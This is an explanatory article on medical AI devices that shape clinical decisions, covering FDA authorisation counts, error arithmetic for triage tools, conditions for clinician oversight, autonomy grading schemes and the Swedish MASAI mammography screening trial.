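# Medical AI devices that shape clinical decisions, and the limits of human oversight

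## What these devices are and what overseeing them requires

A medical AI device is software that uses machine learning for a medical purpose, such as cleaning up an image, measuring an organ or estimating the chance of a disease. Some manufacturers sell it on its own, and others build it into scanners and monitors. The first such products reached the United States market in 1995. Most devices are now used in medical imaging, and a physician nearly always remains formally in charge of diagnosis and treatment. Regulators rely heavily on the physician's role. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect, an arrangement usually called "clinician in the loop". How much protection this gives depends on how much is still undecided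 when the clinician reviews the output.

### One scan, from scanner to treatment

A 60-year-old woman, for example, arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, violent headache. The doctor suspects bleeding inside the skull and orders a CT scan, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the head. Six stages follow: acquiring the images, processing them, setting the order in which scans are read, interpreting the images, making a diagnosis and treating the patient.

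During acquisition a technologist positions her, and the scanner records how much of each X-ray beam passes through her head. Software computes an image from these recordings, and more software may then clean it up. In June 2026 the company Subtle Medical announced FDA clearance for a program that reduces noise in CT images and makes faint contrasts easier to detect, according to Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026). A small bleed can be a faint contrast. However good such a program is, the radiologist will not see what it removes as noise.

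A patient's finished scan joins a queue. A triage tool may move it to the front because it resembles scans with bleeding, which makes other patients wait a little longer. If the tool misses her bleed, she waits while flagged scans are read first.

A radiologist then opens the scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation as its worked example. An AI tool highlights suspect regions on a head CT and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags and interprets the images. Some newer software also writes preliminary report text, as Aidoc's First Read does for chest X-rays. The FDA has given First Read a "breakthrough" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

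People make a decision in the ordinary sense only at this stage. The radiologist signs a report, the emergency doctor weighs it against the examination and the history, and together they reach a diagnosis. Treatment may again depend on measurements made by software. For patients with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous widening of the body's main artery, AI can outline the vessel on the scan, trace its centre line and take the key measurements, which the physician then verifies. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management* considers this way of working the most realistic one in the short term. Surgeons use these measurements to judge whether to operate and which implant will fit.

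### What makes a device decision-shaping

A decision-shaping device is medical software that fixes a significant part of a diagnosis or treatment decision, although a clinician remains formally in charge. The easiest way to recognise one is to ask what happens if the clinician ignores it. An online handbook of drug interactions is a reference tool, because a physician can close the page and leave the case exactly as it was. The radiologist in the example cannot do the same. She cannot ignore the noise reduction, because the cleaned image is the one on her screen, or the queue, because the hours have already passed. She can reject a highlighted region or a drafted sentence, but only after she has seen it.

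Other devices act with no clinician present at the moment of decision. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes LumineticsCore as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without an eye specialist reading them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls an arrangement "human-on-the-loop" when a tool starts an action without prior review and staff check it afterwards. In these cases, at least, it is clear that no physician approved the individual result. Decision-shaping devices cover the wide range between the handbook and LumineticsCore, and *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the full spectrum into five grades of autonomy.

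### How many there are

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The 4 September 2026 version has 1,614 entries, with decisions dated from September 1995 to June 2026. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all of them according to which FDA panel led the review, a rough guide to medical specialty.

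| Lead review panel | Authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 1.7% |
| Hematology | 22 | 1.4% |
| Twelve other panels | 78 | 4.8% |

The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016, 335 in 2025 and another 181 in the first half of 2026. Each entry is one authorisation, so successive versions of a product count separately. Alshahrani merged them and counted 1,195 distinct devices. Imaging machines with built-in AI, such as ultrasound, CT and magnetic resonance scanners, make up 399 of the entries. Outside radiology, the recent growth includes software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy, home tests for sleep apnoea and programs that analyse heart tracings. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports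 that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, such as a language model.

These figures do not show how many devices shape decisions. The list gives the date, submission number, device name, company, panel and product code, but not how much of a decision the device settles. Some of the listed devices surely settle very little. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. Many of the risk scores in emergency departments never come before the agency, since hospitals often develop them locally and, according to BMJ Future Health, without regulation. An authorisation also does not show that any hospital uses the product.

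The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices suggests that much of this software runs before or while the radiologist looks at the image. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA added 211 devices in July 2025, and that the most common product code among them, with 58 clearances, was the one for radiological image processing.

### How such devices go wrong

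A device that looks for a disease can err by missing a patient who has it or by flagging one who does not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is how common the disease is among the people the device examines.

Suppose a haemorrhage tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each, and an emergency department runs it on 1,000 head scans, of which 50 show a bleed. The prevalence is 5 percent. The tool flags 45 of the 50 bleeds and misses 5. Of the 950 scans without a bleed it flags 95 by mistake. The radiologist thus receives 140 flags, and only 45 of them, about 32 percent, are real. In general the share of flags that are real equals

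(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

In an outpatient clinic where 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed, the same tool would find 9 of the 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans and raise 99 false alarms. Only 1 flag in 12 would be correct. A clinician who knows the tool's sensitivity and specificity but not the prevalence in her own clinic cannot tell how far to trust a flag.

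Adjusting a tool to reduce one of the two error rates also increases the other. Most such tools compute a score for each scan and flag the scan if the score exceeds a set value, the operating threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the emergency department raises sensitivity to 98 percent and cuts specificity to 80 percent. The tool then finds four more bleeds and raises 95 more false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold makes this trade-off for every patient, usually long before the radiologist sees any of their scans.

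False alarms are easier for the overseer to catch than missed bleeds. The tool flags the 95 false alarms on her screen, so she can look at them and dismiss them. The 5 missed bleeds are among the 860 scans it did not flag, and she will find them only if she reads those scans too, carefully and in time to help the patients.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Effective oversight is a human's real ability to notice that a device's output is wrong for a patient and to intervene in time. In an international survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who are part of a collaboration between Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, name four conditions for effective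 oversight in a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, the clinician must know the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to contradict it, and be able in practice to step in. Roughly, a clinician needs the first two to notice an error and the other two to act on it.

To oversee a device, clinicians first need to know enough about it to judge its output. Suppose a radiologist reads the head scan of a man with a metal clip from an earlier operation, and the tool reports a low probability of bleeding. If she does not know whether the developer tested it on such patients, she can learn very little from the number, yet it looks the same as every other number she has seen that day. She may not even know that she is using AI, since Alshahrani points out that users may notice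 it less inside a scanner than in a separate program. Often there is also little evidence for her to find. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Such a search can miss unpublished work, but clinicians would not have access to that work either.

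Lack of time also limits oversight. At two minutes each, the 140 flags in the example above take four hours and forty minutes to check, and more than three of those hours go on scans with no bleed. A radiologist with one hour to spare will accept or dismiss most flags at a glance. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, calls this kind of oversight symbolic reassurance, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning the output.

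A junior doctor on a night shift may have the knowledge and time to assess an alert but lack the authority to dismiss it. He may believe the alert is wrong but start the treatment anyway, because the hospital's protocol allows only a consultant to dismiss it and the consultant is in surgery. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions should decide beforehand who reviews, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse a decision. Otherwise, it argues, a checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar legal requirement, as the guidance for healthcare facilities in *The EU AI Act* explains.

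The last condition, practical ability, fails for more mundane reasons. A radiologist who distrusts a cleaned-up image may find that the department didn't keep the original. If she wants to switch off a faulty triage tool, she may find that the department has built its staffing around the tool's queue. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore includes among its requirements that clinicians can continue working safely when the system is unavailable.

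### Precluded and impaired oversight

A clinician may fail to catch an error for two different reasons. Oversight is impaired when she could catch such errors but often doesn't in practice, because of workload or automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other evidence. It is precluded when even a careful clinician in her position could not catch the error, because she lacks the case, the underlying evidence or the time.

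*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 that illustrates impairment. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly. Their oversight worked badly, but it still worked to some extent because they had evidence of their own to judge by. If the AI was wrong every time in the last round, every correct answer went against its advice, so the physicians rejected bad advice in more than half of the cases. The experiment tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and the AI's reliability fell far more abruptly than that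 of a product in use is likely to.

When image processing removes a faint bleed from a scan, the radiologist's oversight is impaired if the original is one click away and she never opens it, and precluded if nobody stored the original. The same error can impair one person's oversight and preclude another's. Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, and *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that omissions are not always apparent from the text it generates. The doctor who was in the room may remember a symptom that the note leaves out, but a colleague who has only the note has no way to notice that it is missing.

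Time pressure makes the boundary between impaired and precluded oversight less sharp than these cases suggest. Oversight is impaired when a clinician has two minutes for a scan that needs two minutes, but is at the end of a twelve-hour shift. With ten seconds for the same scan, oversight is effectively precluded, and it is hard to say exactly where between the two impairment becomes preclusion.

The distinction matters mostly because it affects what a hospital can do. Where oversight is impaired, training, better displays and lighter workloads address the right problem, though they may still not work. In the heart-sound experiment, some physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the last round they did worse than the others, at 52 percent against 65. Where oversight is precluded, such measures cannot work, and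 asking the clinician to sign off anyway may do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

A device can still be checked even when nobody can oversee its use on a single patient. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which somebody tracks the device's performance over many patients and has it retrained or redesigned when that performance drifts. A hospital that compares a triage tool's output with the final diagnoses every month may well discover that the tool misses one bleed in ten, but too late to help the woman with the headache.

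## Why assisting and deciding differ only by degree

How closely a hospital should watch a device depends on how much of the decision is left to the device. Doctors' organisations, regulators and researchers have tried to grade this, mostly on scales that run from helping a clinician to acting alone. Four of these scales rate the same stroke alert differently, one at the bottom, one near the middle, one near the top and one at the very top.

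### Four grading schemes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US physicians use to bill for their services. An appendix to these codes, *CPT Appendix S*, sorts AI software into three categories by its output and the role of that output in care. Under the appendix's May 2026 wording, software is assistive if it supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification from them or drawing a conclusion. A physician must still interpret the data and write the report. Augmentative software turns its input into a new number or category that contributes to the patient's care, but does not interpret that result. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, give the example of software that estimates from a CT scan how far a narrowed heart artery restricts blood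 flow. Autonomous software both derives and interprets such values, with no physician involved at the time. The paper's example is the retinal test for diabetic eye disease.

The AMA further divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it. At level II, the software goes ahead unless a physician cancels the action in time. At level III, it starts treatment by itself and continues until a physician steps in.

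Lyell and colleagues (2021) studied how clinicians and devices divide the work. They examined 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020 and graded each according to the instructions for clinicians in its approval documents.

| Grade | Division of work | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The clinician must confirm the device's output, so both work on the same question | 23 |
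| Autonomous information | The device contributes a finding, such as a measurement of heart function, and the clinician uses it to decide | 12 |
| Autonomous decision | The device settles the task, and the clinician or the device acts on the result | 14 |

Lyell and colleagues also recorded which stage of the clinician's reasoning each device reached. Four devices only improved the presentation of information, 14 analysed it, 29 selected an answer and 2 carried one out. Thus 31 of the 49 at least selected an answer, but only 14 received the grade "autonomous decision". Much of this gap comes from the labels. For example, six devices reported whether a patient had a disease, and five of them counted as assistive because their labels left the decision to the clinician. The label of the sixth, the retinal test IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), had no such sentence. Two investigators working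 separately agreed almost perfectly on these grades (a coefficient of 0.97, against 0.70 for the stages of reasoning), but they were grading what manufacturers had declared, and Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that actual use may differ.

In 2020, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed a five-level model of autonomy in medical AI, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The levels are data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary of the proposal, describes the model as risk-based and meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who monitors the patient and responds to events, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrowly the developer restricts the system to one medical field, health system and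 population. Under conditional automation, a clinician serves as the backup. A fully automated system would work alone in any medical setting. The three researchers thought this was unlikely to be safe in the near term because every new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation.

The last scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) combines two scales. One is the purpose of the information, which can be to inform care, to drive it (by guiding the next test or treatment), or to treat or diagnose directly. The other is the patient's condition, which can be non-serious, serious or critical. Software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition is in category IV, the highest, and each step down either scale lowers the category by one, to a minimum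 of I. A program that maps a skin lesion and diagnoses cancer is therefore in category IV, and one that tracks the lesion's growth to supplement a doctor's other information is in category III.

The IMDRF document mentions that patient safety depends partly on how much users rely on the output and whether they can detect errors in it. It gives neither factor its own scale and accounts for them only indirectly, by noting that an urgent condition may leave the user little time to reflect.

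### One stroke alert, four grades

In some strokes a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, and faster treatment may limit the damage. In February 2018 the FDA allowed Viz.ai to market a program that looks for these blockages on CT images. If the program finds a suspected blockage, it texts a stroke specialist while the first-line doctor or radiologist is still doing the usual review of the images. According to the FDA's announcement, the specialist must then open the images on a clinical workstation. The program saves the time the specialist would otherwise spend waiting for a radiologist's call.

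FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) set the limits for all products of this type. These products may not mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the reading queue, and normal reading remains the default for every patient.

| Scheme | What sets the grade | Grade of the stroke alert | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing taxonomy | Content and role of the output | Assistive | Lowest of three |
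| Division of work | Whether the label has a clinician confirm the output | Autonomous decision | Highest of three |
| Graded autonomy | Monitoring, backup and setting | Level 2 or 3 | Lower middle or middle of five |
| Regulators' scale | Declared role and the patient's condition | Category III | Second highest of four |

Only the autonomous-decision grade comes from a published assessment, in which Lyell and colleagues included this program among 49 devices. The other grades come from applying each scheme's wording to the program, and two of them are open to argument. The AMA lists "suggestive of" among the phrases typical of assistive software, and that phrase suits a message about a suspected blockage. But the message also puts the patient into one of two classes, and deriving a classification is a mark of augmentative software. In Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's model, the program is decision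 support as long as a radiologist reads each scan before anyone acts. If the hospital sends the patient to the operating theatre because of the alert and the radiologist checks later, conditional automation is a better description.

The lowest and highest grades differ largely because they apply to different decisions. Lyell and colleagues graded triage, which the program does entirely by itself. It picks the patient and alerts the specialist, and nobody approves the message first. The AMA's categories concern interpretation and diagnosis, where the program does little, so both grades are correct. A device can decide one question completely and contribute only a hint to the next, so it makes little sense to call it a deciding device without naming the decision.

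IMDRF's scale raises a different difficulty, because it categorises a device by its intended use, and doctors may use it differently. Triage counts as driving care and acute stroke is a critical condition, which puts the alert in category III. But IMDRF's first example of category IV is image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke. The alert's category therefore depends on whether the manufacturer intends doctors to treat on the basis of it. Neither Viz.ai nor the FDA intends that. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that information from real-world use suggested some providers might not know that such products are for triage only. It reminded them that an artery may still be blocked when the software sends no alert. A doctor who is reassured by the absence of an alert is using a category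 III product as if it were in category IV, though its official category stays the same.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, concludes that one label can hide important differences. It recommends describing a system along four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who holds authority. This would certainly describe the stroke alert better, but it would not settle whether assisting and deciding differ in kind. The disagreement between the schemes doesn't settle that either, because schemes can disagree even where a sharp distinction exists. Answering the question requires examining how much the clinician's action changes with the device's output, which the schemes mostly leave out.

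### A simple measure of influence

The following measure is an illustration, not an established clinical statistic. Take one patient and one possible action, such as transferring the patient to a hospital that can remove the clot. Keep everything about the case the same except the device's output. Then

influence = P(action, if the device's output is positive) − P(action, if the device's output is negative),

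where P is the probability that the clinicians take the action. If they ignore the device, the two probabilities are equal and influence is 0. If they always do what the output suggests, influence is 1, and in effect the device decides. A clinician who tends to do the opposite would give a negative value, but that is presumably rare.

Measuring a device's influence requires comparing decisions about the same patient with and without an alert. Suppose a device examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a blocked artery, and sends an alert for 90 of these and for 90 of the other 900. The doctors never read the alerts. They find blockages on their own, transferring 95 percent of the patients who have one and 5 percent of those who don't, and their mistakes are unrelated to the device's. They will transfer 90 of the 180 patients with an alert, or 50 percent, and 50 of the 820 without, or 6 percent.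 A hospital that compared the two groups would find a difference of 44 percentage points and might conclude that the device was influencing care. In fact it had no influence, and the groups differed because the device and the doctors were detecting the same blockages.

No one can observe the same patient both with and without an alert. Researchers can approximate this comparison by showing similar clinicians the same case with different outputs, as experiments on wrong AI suggestions do. The measure also needs adapting for devices without a yes-or-no output. For a noise-reduction program, for example, researchers could compare what radiologists do after seeing the processed image with what they do after seeing the original.

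### The same software in two settings

A 70-year-old man with slurred speech, a weak right arm and a scan that is hard to read might arrive at a quiet clinic in the afternoon, where an experienced radiologist opens the scan within minutes. If the software sends an alert, the chance that the clinic transfers him is 55 percent. Without an alert it is 35 percent, because the radiologist sometimes acts on her own doubts. The alert's influence is the difference between these probabilities, 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2.

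The same man might instead arrive at a hospital at three in the morning, when one emergency doctor is looking after thirty patients and the radiologist on call is two hours behind. The chance of a transfer is 90 percent with an alert but only 10 percent without one, because little else would make the doctor think of this patient before the others. Influence is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the software has the same code, operating threshold and label in both places.

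An error does more harm on the night shift than at the clinic. If the software misses the clots of 100 such men in each place, about 20 of those at the clinic lose a transfer that an alert would have brought them, compared with about 80 on the night shift. The harm differs by a factor of four at the same error rate, so the error rate alone is not enough to predict it. The benefit is also larger on the night shift, where correct alerts raise the number of transfers from 10 in 100 to 90. High influence is therefore not a fault in itself, and a hospital with few specialists may want a device that has it.

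A doctor can be highly influenced by an alert and still think for herself. One doctor on the night shift may respond to an alert by opening the scan at once and finding the clot herself, while another may order the transfer without looking. If the patient has a clot, the alert can have an influence of 0.8 on either doctor's decision. If the patient has none, a false alert might raise the first doctor's probability of ordering a transfer from 2 to 7 percent, an influence of 0.05, while the second doctor follows false alerts as readily as true ones. Only the first doctor has effective oversight of false alerts, and neither is likely to catch a clot that the software misses.

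How much a device decides therefore depends on its setting as well as its software. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, call an AI tool's place in the clinical workflow underappreciated, since the tool may prioritize cases before a clinician reviews them or even interpret them without that review. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) goes further and treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. It also describes autonomy as a spectrum with four grades, from software whose output a user considers to software that affects care with no user involved.

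The word "intended" is important in the IMDRF document because a manufacturer can declare that its product is for hospital specialists, but can hardly declare how many patients a specialist will have waiting during a night shift. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same gap in European device law, where the distinction between informing and driving a decision rests on intended purpose, although an AI system's practical influence depends on behaviour.

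### The argument from degree

The settings between the clinic and the night shift form a continuous range. If the radiologist at the clinic is given one more scan to read each hour, then another, she reaches the man's scan a little later each time and with fewer doubts of her own, and the device's influence rises gradually from 0.2 towards 0.8. No single extra scan turns the device from an assistant into a decision-maker. Wherever the boundary is set, say at 0.5, the settings just below and just above it are alike in every way that matters to the patient.

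The physician has the authority to refuse the device's output in both settings. A defender of a difference in kind can point out that this authority is either there or not, but it cannot explain why a missed clot does four times as much harm in one setting as in the other. A physician who approves every output still has full authority, even though the device's influence over her is 1.

Physician approval does little to separate assistive from autonomous software in the AMA's own categories. A physician must interpret the output of assistive software and must accept or reject the recommendation of Level I autonomous software. Frank, who helped write the taxonomy, told the AMA that even autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". If so, "autonomous" describes how much the software has worked out before the physician gets involved, which is a matter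 of degree.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, would object to calling any device a decision-maker. They argue that moral agency requires autonomy and sentience, so only humans can be responsible for a decision, and they oppose fully automated systems in medicine. Their position is compatible with the view that influence comes in degrees, because the measure of influence concerns what caused the transfer, not who must answer for it. A doctor may be wholly responsible for an action that depended almost entirely on a text message, which is one reason people find such cases unfair.

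A better objection is that the measure does not distinguish impaired oversight from precluded oversight. An influence of 1 can mean that a clinician approves everything, which impairs oversight, or that no clinician is there, which precludes it. A hospital cannot tell from the score which of the two it has, so nobody should use the score alone. There is still no sharp line between assisting and deciding, because the two cases differ in what could be repaired, not in how much the device currently decides.

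### The case for a sharp line

Although influence varies by degree and by setting, there are strong practical reasons to use categories. An insurer needs to know which service it is paying for, and it cannot negotiate a price for every degree of influence. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that there was one billing code for AI services in 2021 and that the AMA's panel has since accepted 43 for the years up to 2028. It also argues that stable terms help physicians see how much oversight a product needs and help regulators set lasting policy.

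A clear line between assisting and deciding matters even more for liability. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous systems as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Abramoff has an interest in the question because he is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, but the definition has the obvious merit of settling who is liable for errors before any patient is seen. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak think the division into assistive and autonomous is too crude for judging risk but useful for liability and payment. They would hold the clinician liable for errors with assistive software, and they cite the AMA's recommendation that developers be liable for autonomous software. Liability is harder to assign under conditional automation, where the clinician serves as a backup.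 They make it depend on whether the AI caused the error or the clinician did after taking over.

Approval raises a similar need. Most of the hospitals that will use a product buy it only after a regulator has approved it, so the regulator can't wait for their influence scores. It needs a fixed claim to test, and the manufacturer needs to know in advance which evidence will be enough. The statutes that govern these products also draw such lines.

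All this justifies having a cut-off, but it does not show that the cut-off marks a difference in kind. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a set reading, which is useful for treatment and insurance, though the arteries do not change abruptly at that number. The AMA's line between assistive and augmentative software is a similar cut-off. In 2022 the test was whether the software detects relevant data or analyses them. Applicants and reviewers found that boundary unclear. Since 2026 the test has been whether the software derives a score or classification, so a product near the line could change category even if its code stayed the same.

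Companies can also aim for the convenient side of such cut-offs. A manufacturer that prefers the assistive category has a reason to word its output as "suggestive of" a disease and to add a sentence to the label that leaves the decision to the clinician. Neither step necessarily changes what a tired doctor does at night. If a hospital then takes "assistive" to mean "low influence", it may supervise the device least on the shift where its errors do the most harm. To avoid this, the hospital can use the category only for billing and liability, and measure how often its own night-shift staff act against the device.

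## Devices that choose which cases a clinician sees

A hospital can count how often its staff overrule a device only in cases the staff see. Some devices help decide which scan a radiologist reads next, whether a second radiologist also reads it, or whether anyone reads it at all. The less reading a device leaves to clinicians, the fewer of its errors they can correct.

### Reordering the worklist

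A triage tool like the one for suspected brain bleeds changes only the order in which radiologists read the scans. In *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, Wellnhofer (2022) lists automatic screening of unread studies for emergencies as an essential issue in heart imaging.

Suppose 50 head scans are waiting in random order and one radiologist needs five minutes to read each. The average wait is about 122 minutes. A tool then flags seven of the scans, about the same share as in the emergency department described earlier, and puts them first. Flagged scans now wait 15 minutes on average, and the other 43 wait 140 minutes. The total waiting time is unchanged because the radiologist works no faster. If the tool has a sensitivity of 90 percent, the average wait for patients with a bleed falls to about 28 minutes. But the one in ten whose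 bleed the tool misses waits about 18 minutes longer than without the tool. In a working department, new scans keep arriving, and any that are flagged go ahead of hers too.

The radiologist can override nearly everything this tool does. She can dismiss a flag, open any scan out of turn and reach her own diagnosis from the full images. But she can't correct the delay when the tool misses a bleed, because that scan looks like any other unflagged scan on the list. The emergency doctor is better placed to prevent the delay, since he has examined the patient and can ring the radiologist to say that the scan cannot wait. If he doesn't know that software sorts the list, however, he may assume that an urgent scan will come up by itself.

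False alarms make a triage tool less useful by filling the front of the queue with healthy scans. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes FDA-cleared software that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. If such a tool raised a false alarm in 2 percent of healthy scans for each condition, independently of the others, about 25 percent of healthy scans would carry at least one flag (1 − 0.98¹⁴), and a place near the front would be much less informative. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage algorithms can in some ways slow radiology down, because radiologists must track down every detection and determine whether it is true.

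For chest X-rays, at least, the evidence has not persuaded NICE, which evaluates health technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE (2023) proposed that AI for suspected lung cancer, including AI that prioritises which X-rays clinicians review, be used only in research. In its later guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, NICE also asks for more research.

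### Choosing how many radiologists read a mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the first reader found 63.7 percent of cancers in a Danish screening population, while double reading found 73.9 percent.

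The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the women who most need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before switching on the marks. The software failed to process 342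 examinations, which received standard double reading instead.

At least one radiologist therefore read every examination in the AI group, and the score removed only second readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines these results with the workload figures from Hernström and colleagues and the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

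| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms leading to recall | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which surface between screenings, because they include cancers that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could also be a modest increase, although news reports presented the result as a 12 percent reduction. The trial was designed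 to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity also doesn't show by itself that women benefited. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after screening. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every additional cancer found raises it, whether or not early diagnosis helps the woman. Hernström and colleagues found some reason for optimism, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. Data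 from later screening rounds are needed to show how many of these diagnoses spared women an advanced cancer.

MASAI also combined scores and marks from the software with a new division of labour among radiologists, so nobody can credit the gain to the division of labour alone. Hernström and colleagues intended the visible score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert to cancer when the score was high and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was low. The same bias could presumably lead a single reader to dismiss a real cancer that the software had scored low.

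The single reader in MASAI could still recall any woman, whatever her score, and could send a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The radiologists also used their judgement on flagged cases. For the 1.2 percent of examinations with the highest scores, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women. However, the single reader could not restore an independent second look at a cancer she had overlooked, because she could ask for a second opinion only if she already had a doubt.

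A software update can change which women's mammograms get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the Transpara generation used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under the MASAI rule, the rest would get a single reader, which is 129 of every 1,000 such cancers with the older version and 65 with the newer one, even if the hospital's protocol were unchanged. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers.

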